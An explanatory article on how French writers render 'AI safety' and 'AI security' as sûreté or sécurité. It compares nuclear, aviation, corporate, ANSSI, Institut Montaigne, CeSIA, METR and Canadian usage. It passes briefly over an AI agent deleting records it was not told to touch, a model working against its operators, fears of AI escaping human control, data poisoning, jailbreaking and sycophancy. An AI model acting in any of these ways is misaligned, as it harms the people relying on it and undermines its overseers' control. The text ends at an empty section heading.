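# How French renders "AI safety" and "AI security" with sûreté and sécurité

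## The two French words and their opposite uses in nuclear power and aviation

English-language writing about artificial intelligence separates AI safety from AI security. French has two nouns, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, that could carry the same distinction, but French speakers disagree on which noun goes with which English word, and many use *sécurité* for both. "Safety and security" is usually *sûreté et sécurité* in texts on nuclear power, but *sécurité et sûreté* in texts on civil aviation.

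In English writing about AI, safety means preventing harm from AI systems. If a company asks an AI agent to tidy a database and the agent deletes customer records that nobody told it to touch, that is a safety failure, because the system itself did the damage and there was no attacker. Security means protecting against deliberate attack, whether the target is an AI system or a country. A thief who breaks into a developer's servers and copies a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) has caused a security failure, even if the model works as intended.

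The line between AI safety and AI security is unclear for misuse, such as using a working model to write a computer virus. The harm is deliberate, but nobody has attacked the model. People in the field often count misuse under safety, which complicates translation because several of the French definitions classify harms only by whether somebody meant to cause them.

### One Latin root

Etymology does not settle which word should mean "safety" and which "security", because both go back to the Latin *securitas*, freedom from care. In a 1969 speech, *Radioprotection et sécurité*, F. Duhamel, then president of the French radiation protection society, described how each word reached French. *Sécurité* is a learned borrowing from the Latin noun. *Sûreté* was formed from the French adjective *sûr*, which popular speech had shortened from the same root.

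Duhamel admitted that he and his colleagues wavered between the two words. He suggested that *sûreté* might name the abstract side of protection, its methods and organisation, and *sécurité* the concrete side, the devices and their operation, but he called this only a vague indication. Intent plays no part in the proposal, since he mentioned conflict between people only to set it aside, and the rest of his classification concerns accidents. *Sûreté nucléaire* covered keeping the reactor intact, *sûreté radiologique* covered limiting people's exposure when something goes wrong, and *sécurité mécanique* meant the simple barriers that keep staff out of a dangerous zone. So a senior figure in the French nuclear world was already using *sûreté* for the prevention of accidents in 1969, but he had not yet reserved *sécurité* for the prevention of attacks.

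The fullest guidance on everyday usage is *Différence entre sécurité, sûreté et sécuritaire*, from the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF), the public body that advises on French usage in Québec. It treats the nouns as synonyms when they mean the absence of risk or threat. For example, it accepts either noun for protecting digital infrastructure from activity that could compromise national security. It says *sécurité* is much more common in modern French and has replaced *sûreté* in many uses. *Sûreté* is still used for several things linked by the idea of confidence, including the reliability of a tyre, the steadiness of an engraver's hand, and police forces such as the Sûreté du Québec.

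Some set phrases allow only one of the nouns. A seat belt is a *ceinture de sécurité* and a security guard is an *agent de sécurité*, but a safety pin is an *épingle de sûreté* and a safety match is an *allumette de sûreté*. The safety catch on a gun can take either noun. The seat belt and the safety pin both guard against accidents but take different nouns, so a distinction between accidents and attacks doesn't explain the list.

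The general entry for *sûreté* in the OQLF's terminology database covers anything that offers guarantees of protection or that people can count on with certainty, and it gives "security" as the English equivalent. The second part of that definition would also fit a dependable machine, and engineers use this sense in *sûreté de fonctionnement*, roughly "dependability". The OQLF remarks that speakers hesitate between *sûreté* and *sécurité* because the two are so close.

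### Nuclear power

The two words have more fixed meanings among nuclear specialists. The French legal definitions are in article L591-1 of the environmental code and date from a statute on nuclear transparency, the *Loi no 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006* (2006). *Sûreté nucléaire* means the technical and organisational measures taken to prevent accidents or limit their effects, both in the design, operation and dismantling of nuclear installations and in the transport of radioactive substances. This is very nearly what English speakers call nuclear safety. The first article of the *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24* (2024) widened the aim to include protecting human health and the environment more generally, so older quotations of the definition lack this addition.

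It would be natural to expect *sécurité nucléaire* to be the other half of the pair, protection against attack. In the code it is something larger. The regulator of the time, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), quotes the definition in *Les principes de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection*, a chapter of its report on 2024. *Sécurité nucléaire* comprises four things:

- *sûreté nucléaire*;
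- radiation protection;
- the prevention of malicious acts and the fight against them;
- civil protection measures after an accident.

In French law, *sécurité* includes *sûreté*. The code has no single noun for protection against attack alone, so it uses the phrase *la prévention et la lutte contre les actes de malveillance*.

The use of *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters. The English title of the IAEA (2022) glossary includes "Nuclear Safety and Security", and the French edition has *la sûreté et la sécurité nucléaires*, in that order. The bilingual cover of a report by the agency's director general, *Sécurité nucléaire* (2022), gives the English title as "Nuclear Security". In the debate about AI, "nuclear usage" means this pairing.

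French officials use both senses of *sécurité nucléaire* and know that they differ. In *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026), the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR), which replaced ASN in January 2025, uses the term in the IAEA's sense, for the protection of nuclear materials, sites and transport against malicious acts. It adds in brackets that this sense is narrower than the one in article L591-1. ASNR regulates *sûreté*, while a senior defence and security official at the ministry for ecological transition oversees *sécurité* in the narrow sense, with separate rules under the defence code.

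The names of institutions still use sécurité in the wide sense. The 2006 statute that contains the broad definition also created a Haut Comité pour la transparence et l'information sur la sécurité nucléaire, whose field includes reactor accidents. A reader who knows only the IAEA's distinction between safety and security would take this for a committee on terrorism and theft.

### Aviation, transport and company security

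In civil aviation, sûreté means protection from attack and sécurité means the prevention of accidents, the reverse of their use in nuclear power. The European Union's regulation on protecting flights from attack has "security" in its English title and sûreté in its French one. The regulation that sets up the EU's agency for preventing crashes uses "safety" and sécurité.

In aviation, safety is *sécurité* and security is *sûreté*, the reverse of the IAEA's pair. Regulation 300/2008 deals with acts of unlawful interference, such as hijacking and sabotage, and its subject is "civil aviation security" in English and *la sûreté de l'aviation civile* in French. It replaced rules that the EU had adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it covers the screening of passengers and baggage, cargo, and access to airports. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has that English name in its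 founding article, *Establishment and functions of the Agency*. Its French name is the Agence de l'Union européenne pour la sécurité aérienne, as in the European Commission's evaluation of the agency, *Rapport de la Commission au Parlement européen et au Conseil* (2023).

Even official summaries of aviation law sometimes mix up safety and security, in both French and English. The European Parliament's French summary of Regulation 300/2008 uses *sûreté* throughout its text but carries the heading *Sécurité de l'aviation civile* (2008). The English version, *Civil aviation security* (2008), has the right heading but opens by giving the purpose as common rules on "civil aviation safety".

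A draft from the European Commission, *Annexe du règlement de la Commission modifiant le règlement (CE) nº 300/2008* (2025), uses both words in one definition. It describes an *incident de sûreté* as an event that compromises, or could compromise, the *sécurité* of passengers, crew, ground staff and the public. Here *sûreté* means protection against attack, and *sécurité* means that the people protected are free from harm. This loosely resembles the French environmental code, which also treats *sécurité* as the broader goal and *sûreté* as one means to it, though in a nuclear plant *sûreté* means preventing accidents. Computers have since made the distinction less clear in aviation. According to the European Parliament's summary of a later reform, the safety agency's mandate now includes the aspects of *sûreté* that affect *sécurité*, such as cybersecurity.

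Specialists in road and urban transport use the two words as the airlines do. The OQLF has a second entry for *sûreté*, for intelligent transport systems, which defines it as the state that results from protecting people and property against inappropriate or malicious acts or sabotage. The English equivalent is again "security", and a note pairs *sécurité* with "safety". According to the note, these precise meanings apply only in the specialist field. The OQLF says the words are hard to tell apart in ordinary speech because people treat them as synonyms, in English as well as in French.

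Companies use the two words as aviation does. A firm's *sûreté* department typically deals with theft, espionage and threats to staff, while fire drills and workplace accidents fall under *sécurité*. *Intelligence artificielle et sûreté des entreprises*, a study by Jutteau, Loisel and colleagues from the École de guerre économique in Paris, defines *sûreté* as the technical, human and organisational means of reducing exclusively malicious risks. *Sécurité*, which the study translates as "safety", mainly concerns accidental risks.

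The study's preface shows how hard it is to keep to this distinction. Its author, the head of information systems at an operator of essential services, warns that people may manipulate AI systems or use them maliciously, and calls this a new challenge for those in charge of *sécurité*. By the study's definition a few pages later, the word should have been *sûreté*. Compound words add to the difficulty, since protection against hackers is called *cybersécurité* in French but the study lists it among the tasks of *sûreté*.

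In a footnote to *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France* (2024), Philippe Lorino, a management scholar at ESSEC Business School, writes that *sûreté* generally covers intentional malicious acts and *sécurité* covers accidents, as in aviation, and that the nuclear field reverses the two. Transport and corporate practice support him, but he offers no count of usage. A general rule that needs both nouns also fits poorly with the OQLF's account of everyday French, in which *sécurité* has taken over many of the uses of *sûreté*. GAENA, a French group that writes information sheets on nuclear power, is more cautious. *Sûreté et sécurité nucléaire* (2024) describes the words as identical by etymology and attributes the difference to practice, which varies between company cultures.

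| Field | Word for safety | Word for security |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, IAEA texts | *sûreté* | *sécurité* |
| Nuclear power, French environmental code | *sûreté* | no single noun; *sécurité* covers safety and security together |
| Civil aviation, EU law | *sécurité* | *sûreté* |
| Intelligent transport, OQLF | *sécurité* | *sûreté* |
| Company protection | *sécurité* | *sûreté* |
| Everyday French | usually *sécurité* | usually *sécurité* |

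The table shows three possible conventions for AI. In nuclear power, *sûreté* means safety and *sécurité* means security, while in aviation the meanings are reversed. In everyday usage, shown in the last row, *sécurité* covers both, and readers infer from context which one the writer means.

### The adjectives

Translators cannot avoid the problem by using adjectives. "Safe AI" and "secure AI" are as common in English as the nouns, but French has three candidates, *sûr*, *sécurisé* and *sécuritaire*, which do not correspond neatly to *sûreté* and *sécurité*.

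The adjective *sûr* means safe, but also certain or reliable. It is the ordinary word for "safe" even in fields where specialists use *sûreté* to mean security. The EU's aviation safety agency, whose French name includes *sécurité*, published a short guide called *En quoi l'aviation est-elle sûre?* ("In what way is aviation safe?"). In aviation, then, a safe flight is *sûr*, but its safety is *sécurité*, and *sûreté*, the noun formed from *sûr*, means protection from hijackers.

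*Sécurisé*, the past participle of *sécuriser* (to make secure), usually describes something protected, such as an online payment or a locked site. *Une IA sécurisée* therefore suggests a system protected against intruders.

*Sécuritaire* has different meanings in Québec and France. The OQLF accepts it for something that presents little or no danger, and notes that this sense is particular to Québec. It distinguishes the adjective from *de sécurité*, which describes objects meant to protect. For example, construction workers wear *chaussures de sécurité* so that they can work *de façon sécuritaire*. In France the adjective means "relating to security", and in politics it often describes a hard line on law and order. *Une IA sécuritaire* therefore means a safe AI system in Montréal, but a reader in Paris may well take it to mean AI for police surveillance.

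## The case for sûreté as the word for AI safety

The main argument for *sûreté* is that *sécurité* already has another meaning in computing. *Sécurité informatique* and *cybersécurité* mean protection against hackers, so a French reader who sees *sécurité de l'IA* may reasonably expect a text about stolen model weights. If *sûreté* means safety, *sécurité* can keep meaning security, and a French text can distinguish the two wherever an English one does.

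Sometimes only the words "safety" and "security" distinguish an institution's old name from its new one. Britain's AI Safety Institute helped run the secretariat of the *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), the French edition of a scientific report by 96 experts. By the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it had become the UK AI Security Institute. A translator who uses *sécurité* for both English words would give the institute the same French name before and after, so French readers would miss the change.

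Using *sûreté* to mean safety also has precedents outside AI. The word already has that meaning in the nuclear field, and French engineers in many industries use the term *sûreté de fonctionnement* when they study how a machine might fail without being attacked.

### ANSSI's test

The clearest official use of *sûreté* in this sense is in *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle*, an undated note by ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency and a member of INESIA, the state's AI evaluation institute. ANSSI wanted to define which weaknesses of AI systems count as cybersecurity problems.

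ANSSI treats the cybersecurity of an AI system like that of any other system, as the study of its vulnerabilities and of the measures that remedy them. The aim is to guarantee three *propriétés de sécurité* against an attacker: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (they cannot put the system out of action). ANSSI looks for vulnerabilities in the individual components, in how they fit together, and in the system's links to the organisation's wider network.

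ANSSI then adds that AI systems differ from other systems in having at least one component that contains a model trained statistically on data, so the analysis has to include the training. Anyone who corrupts the training data also corrupts the model and the system that uses it. An attacker's access can range from sending queries through an interface to rewriting part of the training data.

ANSSI does not count wrong answers, hallucinations (plausible but false output) or poor performance as cybersecurity problems. It assigns them to *sûreté de fonctionnement*, and puts the English word "safety" in brackets after the French term. In a diagram, it classifies a problem as *cybersécurité* if an attacker with malicious intent is present, and as *sûreté de fonctionnement* otherwise.

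A fault that no attacker caused can still make an attack possible. In one of ANSSI's three examples, staff describe in plain language what they want from a firewall, the software that filters traffic into a network, and an AI system writes the rules. If the model makes a mistake, overly lax rules may go straight into the firewall, and an attacker can then exploit them to enter the network. The bad rules are a failure of *sûreté de fonctionnement*, while the break-in falls under *cybersécurité*. ANSSI considers such faults only for their effect on cybersecurity.

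The test is easy to apply to most cases. An agent that deletes customer records by mistake is a *sûreté* problem, and a thief who copies a model's weights is a *sécurité* problem. Misuse is harder to place. The user has malicious intent, so it does not fit ANSSI's description of *sûreté de fonctionnement*, but the AI system's confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact, so its cybersecurity has not been breached either. A model that works against its own operators is also hard to place on the diagram, since its behaviour may look hostile but there is no human attacker.

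### Dependability and AI safety

ANSSI's "safety" is a loose translation of *sûreté de fonctionnement*, which in English is usually "dependability", meaning justified trust that a system will work as it should. In engineering, dependability is broader than safety because it also includes reliability, availability and ease of maintenance. For example, a train that never leaves the depot is safe, but it isn't dependable because it is never available for use.

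Engineers' vocabulary supports *sûreté* less than it first appears to. French engineers use *sûreté* for dependability as a whole, but they often call the part that prevents harm *sécurité*. Their abbreviation for the parts of dependability is FMDS, for *fiabilité, maintenabilité, disponibilité, sécurité*. In the English equivalent, RAMS, the S stands for "safety".

Dependability is also much narrower than AI safety as researchers use the term. One of its standard tools is AMDEC, the French name for failure mode, effects and criticality analysis. Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* (2024), a policy paper from a French think tank, explains how it works. A team lists every way in which a system might fail and gives each one three scores, which it multiplies:

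criticality = frequency × severity × detection

Suppose the team scores each factor from 1 to 10, with higher detection scores for faults that are harder to notice. A wrong prediction that is fairly common (6), moderately harmful (5) and hard to notice (8) has a criticality of 6 × 5 × 8 = 240. If the team's limit is 100, it must change the design or add monitoring until the criticality falls below 100.

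The method works best when engineers know what a system is for and can list how it might fail. Institut Montaigne notes that most products in industries such as cars and aerospace have a clearly defined use, while a general-purpose AI model has a great many uses. AI safety researchers also worry about problems that a list of faults may not capture, such as whether a model has learned the goals its makers intended, and whether people could stop it if it had not. A model could reliably pursue the wrong goal. So *sûreté de l'IA*, as a translation of "AI safety", has to cover far more than *sûreté de fonctionnement*.

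### Institut Montaigne and a Québec example

Milo Rignell's earlier paper for the Institut Montaigne, *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023), does give *sûreté* this wider meaning. One of its headings is *Un enjeu de sécurité et un impératif de sûreté*. Rignell uses *sécurité* for the danger that people will use AI maliciously, for example by using a drug-discovery system to find lethal molecules. He uses *sûreté* for the danger that the system will fail. His example is a cancer detector that had learned to look for rulers, because photographs of malignant tumours more often included one.

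Rignell gives "AI safety" as the English for this sense of *sûreté*. Following the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American think tank, he divides the subject into robustness in unfamiliar situations, explainability and transparency, and the correct specification of a system's objectives. The last, often called alignment, is central to AI safety research. Rignell also compares AI with nuclear technology throughout, so his choice of nouns fits the analogy.

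Rignell and ANSSI both use *sûreté* for safety, but they draw its boundary differently. Under robustness, Rignell describes a malicious person who makes a few marks on a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. He treats this as *sûreté*, but by ANSSI's test it would be *cybersécurité* because there is an attacker.

The wording is not consistent within the papers either. The 2023 paper quotes Britain's AI strategy in a French translation that renders "AI safety" as *sécurité de l'IA*. The 2024 paper, also by Rignell, calls the new institutes in Britain, the United States and Singapore *Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA*. One of its page headers reads *Pour une Autorité de sûreté de l'IA*, which is not the paper's title and may be left over from a draft. But the paper's section on *risques de sécurité* includes the fear that an AI system could spread online and escape human control,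 which need not involve an attacker.

The same paper has two translations of "AI Safety Level", the AI company Anthropic's term for a set of precautions that become stricter as models become more dangerous. The text has *niveaux de sûreté de l'IA*, and the table that follows has *niveau de sécurité*. Anthropic modelled its levels on American rules for handling dangerous biological material, which the paper calls *normes de sécurité biologique*, and this may be why the table has *sécurité*.

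Some writers in Québec use the nouns in the same way as Institut Montaigne. In their briefing *La sécurité de l'IA*, the criminologists Jasic and Dupont (2024) write of "la sécurité (security) et la sûreté (safety)". By *sécurité* they mean protecting the confidentiality, integrity and accessibility of a system's data. They group *sûreté* with ethics, citing discrimination by algorithms and people's physical safety as examples. The distinction helped them choose what to read. For instance, they left out a framework from the American standards agency NIST because it was mainly about *sûreté* and fairness.

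Jasic and Dupont include attacks that criminals carry out with AI, such as personalised phishing emails, under *sécurité*. Institut Montaigne's 2023 paper also puts misuse under *sécurité*. Some French readers will therefore take *sûreté de l'IA* to exclude misuse, which the English term "AI safety" often includes.

### European and international texts

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter called "Safety and Security". According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. A French description of the code refers to *le chapitre sur la sûreté et la sécurité*, which follows nuclear usage if the nouns are in the same order as the English. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reverses the two nouns in its French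 translation. Both phrases are weak evidence, because only the order suggests which French noun translates which English one.

The EU's other French texts on AI do not clearly support *sûreté*. The European Commission's French list of requirements for trustworthy AI has *robustesse technique et sécurité* where the English has "technical robustness and safety", and explains that AI systems must be *sécurisés* (secure) and *sûrs* (safe). The French version of the AI Act, in the Journal officiel de l'Union européenne (2024), describes AI that is *digne de confiance et sûre* (trustworthy and safe). As in aviation, the adjective *sûr* does not help to decide between the nouns.

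The French versions of the International AI Safety Report changed from *sécurité* to *sûreté*. The interim version of May 2024 was titled *rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l'IA avancée*. The full report of January 2025 uses *sûreté* in its title and subtitle, but the header on its title page still has *sécurité de l'IA avancée*, the same wording as in the interim title. The most likely explanation is that somebody decided to change the noun and forgot to update the header.

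The wording changed in the body of the report as well as in the title. The January 2025 text refers to developers providing *preuves de sûreté* before they release a model, where the interim version used *garantie de sécurité*. In a note on the latest AI results, the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, mentions their implications for both *sûreté* and *sécurité*. According to the text, people can also enjoy the benefits of AI *en toute sécurité* ("safely") only if somebody manages the risks. The phrase is consistent with the title because it is an everyday idiom that a translator can use whatever the technical term is.

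The *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* also gives *sûreté* a wider scope than nuclear specialists do. Besides malfunctions, the report covers malicious uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and social effects such as job losses. Its *sûreté de l'IA* is as broad as the English "AI safety" and includes the misuse that Institut Montaigne and the Québec criminologists put under *sécurité*.

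The 2026 edition does not yet show whether the new noun will last, because Bengio's French-language website lists the report (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) under its English title, with an English abstract.

### Readers from aviation and company security

The most serious objection to *sûreté* is that many readers already associate it with guards and intruders, because they know the word from airports, company *sûreté* departments or the Québec police. They may take *sûreté de l'IA* to mean protecting AI systems from intruders, or even using AI for policing. A reader from aviation may misunderstand *sûreté* without realizing it, whereas someone who reads *sécurité de l'IA* may wonder which meaning the writer intended.

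Supporters of *sûreté* can answer that AI is a branch of computing, where the usual word for protection against intruders is *cybersécurité*. ANSSI, whose job is to defend against attackers, still uses *sûreté* for failures that involve no attacker. A reader who sees the word in a discussion of hallucinations or faulty predictions is unlikely to think of airport screening. Keeping *sécurité* for safety could also confuse readers who know the IAEA's usage, because they could take it to mean protection against attackers.

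This answer is fairly convincing for technical texts, but less so for guidance aimed at companies. ANSSI's note and the corporate study by Jutteau, Loisel and colleagues both use *sûreté* about AI, but in opposite senses, and a company's head of *sûreté* could read both.

Writers can prevent the confusion by adding the English word. ANSSI, Institut Montaigne and the Québec criminologists all do so, which suggests they did not expect the French noun to be clear on its own. The English word fits easily in brackets in a sentence, but there is seldom room for it in the title of a report or the name of an institute.

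## The case for sécurité as the word for AI safety

French speakers who translate "AI safety" as *sécurité de l'IA* may be following either of two conventions. In aviation usage, *sécurité* means safety and *sûreté* means security. In the other convention, *sécurité* means both, and writers use *cybersécurité* when discussing hackers. Readers can tell which convention a writer follows only when the writer also translates "security".

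### Aviation usage in writing about AI

The clearest statement of aviation usage in the AI field comes from CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA), a Paris non-profit that began in March 2024 and campaigns for more attention to the risks of AI. Its English name is the French Center for AI Safety. When it announced its launch on LessWrong, an English-language forum where people often discuss AI safety, it added a footnote to its French name: "'Safety' usually translates to 'Sécurité' in French, and 'Security' translates to 'Sûreté'." Without the note, English speakers could have taken the group for a cybersecurity centre, because *sécurité* looks like "security".

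CeSIA gave no reasons for choosing *sécurité*, but there are good ones. People who work for airlines, airports and corporate *sûreté* departments already use *sécurité* for safety and *sûreté* for security. Campaigners for stricter AI rules, including CeSIA, also cite aviation as a model, so they could borrow its vocabulary along with its methods.

The second half of the footnote is harder to defend than the first, because computing already uses *sécurité* for protection against attack. The OQLF called its collection of 450 French terms for the field *Le Vocabulaire de la sécurité informatique*. ANSSI's full name is the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information, which another footnote in the launch announcement translates as "National Cybersecurity Agency of France". Applied strictly, CeSIA's rule would make the theft of a model's weights a failure of *sûreté*, even though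 the state agency that deals with such thefts has *sécurité* in its name.

Not everyone close to CeSIA follows the rule either. At its launch, CeSIA listed Milo Rignell as a board member, and his papers for Institut Montaigne mostly use *sûreté* for AI safety.

METR's *Exemple de Cadre de Sécurité et de Sûreté (Projet)* looks like a second example of aviation usage. The document (version 1.0, dated 7 April 2025) is a sample of the framework an AI company writes to explain how it will manage catastrophic risks. The English original is titled *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, so "Safety" became *Sécurité* and "Security" became *Sûreté*. METR translated the document with a large language model and warns that the French may contain errors.

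The French text keeps this order whenever the two nouns appear together. "Safety and Security Model Reports", for example, are *Rapports de Sécurité et de Sûreté des Modèles*. But *sûreté* appears only beside *sécurité*. When the English text uses "security" alone, the French text uses *sécurité*, which is also its word for "safety".

This makes some passages hard to follow. The summary of the English version lists "safety mitigations", such as filtering the training data, and "security mitigations", such as encrypting the model's weights. In the French version these become *mesures d'atténuation de sécurité* and *mesures de sécurité*, so readers have to work out the difference from the examples. Another passage discusses a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The company should base this argument on improved security, control and alignment, so in French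 a *dossier de sécurité* rests partly on better *sécurité*, which sounds circular.

The translation renders the framework's security goals as *objectifs de sécurité*, where aviation usage would call for *objectifs de sûreté*. The body of the translation therefore follows single-word usage, with *sécurité* for both safety and security, and uses *sûreté* only to avoid writing *sécurité et sécurité*. A language model tends to reproduce patterns that are common in its training text, so the translation is weak evidence that French writers often use *sécurité* for both meanings. It is not evidence that a French speaker at METR considered the two nouns and chose aviation usage.

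### One word for both

Using the single word *sécurité* has the advantage of being ordinary French. Product safety, for example, is *sécurité des produits*, so most readers already know that *sécurité* can mean protection from accidents. Pollsters can use the word in a question without defining it. In an OpinionWay survey that CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reported in 2026, 62% of respondents wanted AI to be directed above all towards *la sécurité, les droits et l'éthique*, and 21% preferred performance and innovation.

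The same survey shows a drawback of using a broad word. The English version of the newsletter has "safety, rights and ethics", but some respondents who chose *sécurité* may have been thinking of stolen personal data or terrorism, and the survey does not separate these concerns.

Using *sécurité* for both accidents and deliberate harm would also save writers from having to classify misuse, which fits neither side of ANSSI's test well.

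*Recommandations de FLI pour le Sommet pour l'Action sur l'IA* (Bello, 2025) uses *sécurité* in this broad sense. Imane Bello wrote the recommendations for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, and FLI addressed them to the French president and his special envoy. She uses *la sécurité de l'IA avancée* for the subject of the interim international report, which ranges from biological weapons and scams to bias and loss of control.

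Bello also uses *sécurité* for the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul and for the national AI safety institutes. She calls "safety washing", which means making a company look more careful than it is, *blanchiment de sécurité* and gives the English in brackets. She switches to *cybersécurité* when she discusses protecting essential national systems from hackers.

The recommendations use *sûreté* only next to *sécurité*, as METR's translation does. For example, a passage on Chinese regulation mentions *évaluations de sécurité et de sûreté*. Bello does not explain how the two terms differ, and the text supports neither the nuclear nor the aviation usage.

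She also uses *sécurité* in the title of the full international report, which she calls the *Rapport international sur la sécurité de l'IA*. METR does the same, although the French edition has *sûreté*. Both link to the English edition, so they may have translated the title themselves without checking the French one.

*Cybersécurité* cannot replace "security" everywhere. In METR's framework, protecting a model's weights includes background checks on staff and physical barriers at data centres, as well as encryption and software updates. The French heading for all of this is *Mesures de sécurité*, and *cybersécurité* appears in a subheading for general good practice. *Protection des poids du modèle* (protection of the model's weights) could serve as a single term for these measures, but it would not cover attacks on a country, which fall under *sécurité nationale*.

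Using *sécurité* for both safety and security works best when a text is mainly about safety and mentions security only occasionally. Texts that compare the two need a longer phrase each time, or a second noun, to distinguish them.

### Canada

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is called the Institut canadien de la *sécurité* de l'IA (ICSIA) in French. This is a stronger precedent than a campaign group's choice because the Canadian government works in both languages. The institute's opening was announced on 12 November 2024, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that runs a research programme for it.

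The programme covers what English speakers call AI safety. Its researchers study how to reduce the short-term and long-term risks of advanced AI systems, including technical and social problems. In its description of the programme, CIFAR calls the whole field *sécurité de l'IA* and does not use *sûreté*. The word *cybersécurité* appears in the name of a University of Waterloo institute for cybersecurity and privacy.

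The institute's name is likely to influence other people's wording. In early 2025, CIFAR invited grant applications for *projets sur la sécurité de l'IA*, then for *Réseaux de solutions pour la sécurité de l'IA* (solution networks for AI safety). French-speaking applicants had a practical reason to use the same term. One member of the programme's research council also has *Confiance et sécurité de l'IA* in her job title at Amii, an AI institute in Edmonton.

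Canadian usage is still not uniform. In May 2024, six months before the institute opened, Jasic published the briefing *La sécurité de l'IA*, which uses *sécurité* for security and *sûreté* for safety. A Canadian reader could see *sécurité de l'IA* used twice in one year, first for protecting systems and data, and then for AI safety, which the briefing had largely set aside.

### A test on CeSIA's newsletter

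CeSIA publishes its newsletter in French and English, so readers can check whether its writers follow the convention in its launch footnote. The July 2026 issue, *Attachez vos ceintures*, is a good test because it discusses both aviation and AI. The opening article compares the EU's rules for large aircraft with its AI Act. Aircraft makers must show that any failure capable of destroying a plane has a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and the EU's aviation safety agency checks their evidence. The article objects that developers of AI models assess themselves.

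Apart from *cybersécurité*, the issue has seven French phrases with *sécurité* or *sûreté* that correspond to "safety" or "security" in the English version.

| French | English | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Agence de l'Union européenne pour la sécurité aérienne* | European Union Aviation Safety Agency | aircraft |
| *normes de sûreté* | safety standards | aircraft |
| *garanties de sécurité* | safety guarantees | AI |
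| *évaluation de la sécurité* | safety evaluation | an AI model |
| *la sûreté domine l'agenda* | safety tops the agenda | AI governance |
| *failles de sécurité* | security flaws | AI models |
| *institut public britannique de sécurité de l'IA* | the UK's public AI security institute | AI |

In the seven pairs, "safety" is *sécurité* three times and *sûreté* twice, and "security" is *sécurité* both times. Using *sécurité* for both words fits five pairs, the nuclear convention fits four, and the aviation convention, the one in CeSIA's footnote, fits three. The counts are too small to rank the conventions, and the agency's name was fixed in advance.

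The most surprising phrase is *normes de sûreté*, which aviation specialists would take to mean rules against hijacking and sabotage. The article is mainly about preventing crashes, and the English has "safety standards". The aircraft standard does include some rules against attacks, such as the requirement that cockpit doors withstand intruders and gunfire. Still, by both aviation usage and CeSIA's own footnote, the phrase should have been *normes de sécurité*.

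Using *sûreté* to mean safety could lead a reader to misread a result. CeSIA analysed 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and found that 73% mentioned safety, or *sûreté* in the French version. A reader who had learned from the footnote that *sûreté* means security would conclude that governments, companies and campaigners were mostly worried about attacks.

An issue from around May 2026 is more consistent. There, *sécurité* corresponds to "safety" four times and to "security" once, in *sécurité nationale*, and *sûreté* does not appear, which fits the use of a single word throughout.

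The English version of the May issue also mistakenly refers to Britain's "AI Safety Institute", which had by then become the AI Security Institute. The French version has *institut britannique de sécurité de l'IA*, nearly the same phrase as in July, when the English version had "security". If somebody translated the May item from French, they could not have known from this phrase which English word to use.

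The July issue shows that CeSIA does not always follow its own rule, and that a French group with *Sécurité* in its name can still write *sûreté* when it means safety. The reason is unclear from the issue. Different people may have written the opening article and the news items, or one writer may have varied the nouns to avoid repetition, as French writers often do. A single newsletter also cannot show how common each usage is among French people who work on AI.

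### What terminology bodies recommend

An official term could give writers a reason to use the same noun. In France, the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française recommends French equivalents for new foreign terms and publishes them in the Journal officiel. Its brochure, *50 termes clés de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), has entries for "chatbot" (*dialogueur*), "prompt" (*instruction*) and "deepfake" (*infox vidéo*), but none for "AI safety", "AI security" or "alignment".

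The brochure contains only a selection of the more than 9,500 terms in FranceTerme, the official database. But the commission did not include AI safety among its 50 key ideas in AI, even though more than half the terms it chose date from the 2020s. The brochure does use the word *sécurité* in its definition of "edge computing" (processing data near its source), where it mentions better *sécurité des données*. This means data security, so the commission uses *sécurité* here as computer specialists do.

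The OQLF updated its AI vocabulary on 7 May 2026, and it now covers more than 200 concepts. Université Laval's *Nommer l'IA en français pour mieux la comprendre, l'encadrer et innover* (2026) describes the update but mentions no entry for AI safety. A professor in Sherbrooke who blogs as tdhock picked 27 favourite terms, and AI safety is not among them. Neither source lists the whole vocabulary, so an entry may still exist.

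Both accounts do mention terms for particular problems that AI safety researchers study. "Jailbreaking", or bypassing a model's safeguards, is *débridage*, and "AI sycophancy", a model's tendency to flatter its users, is *complaisance de l'intelligence artificielle*. Jean-François Lalonde, a computer engineering professor whose institute contributed to the vocabulary, told Université Laval that a French word for jailbreaking would help public debate about *la sécurité* of generative systems. Jailbreaking involves both a person trying to defeat a safeguard and a model that may then cause harm, so his *sécurité* could mean security, safety or both.

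## The words used at the Paris summit and for INESIA, and the confusion they cause

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed its short declaration. The declaration has an English version and two French ones, so readers can compare how government translators translated "safe", "secure" and "safety" in the same sentences.

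### Three versions of the declaration

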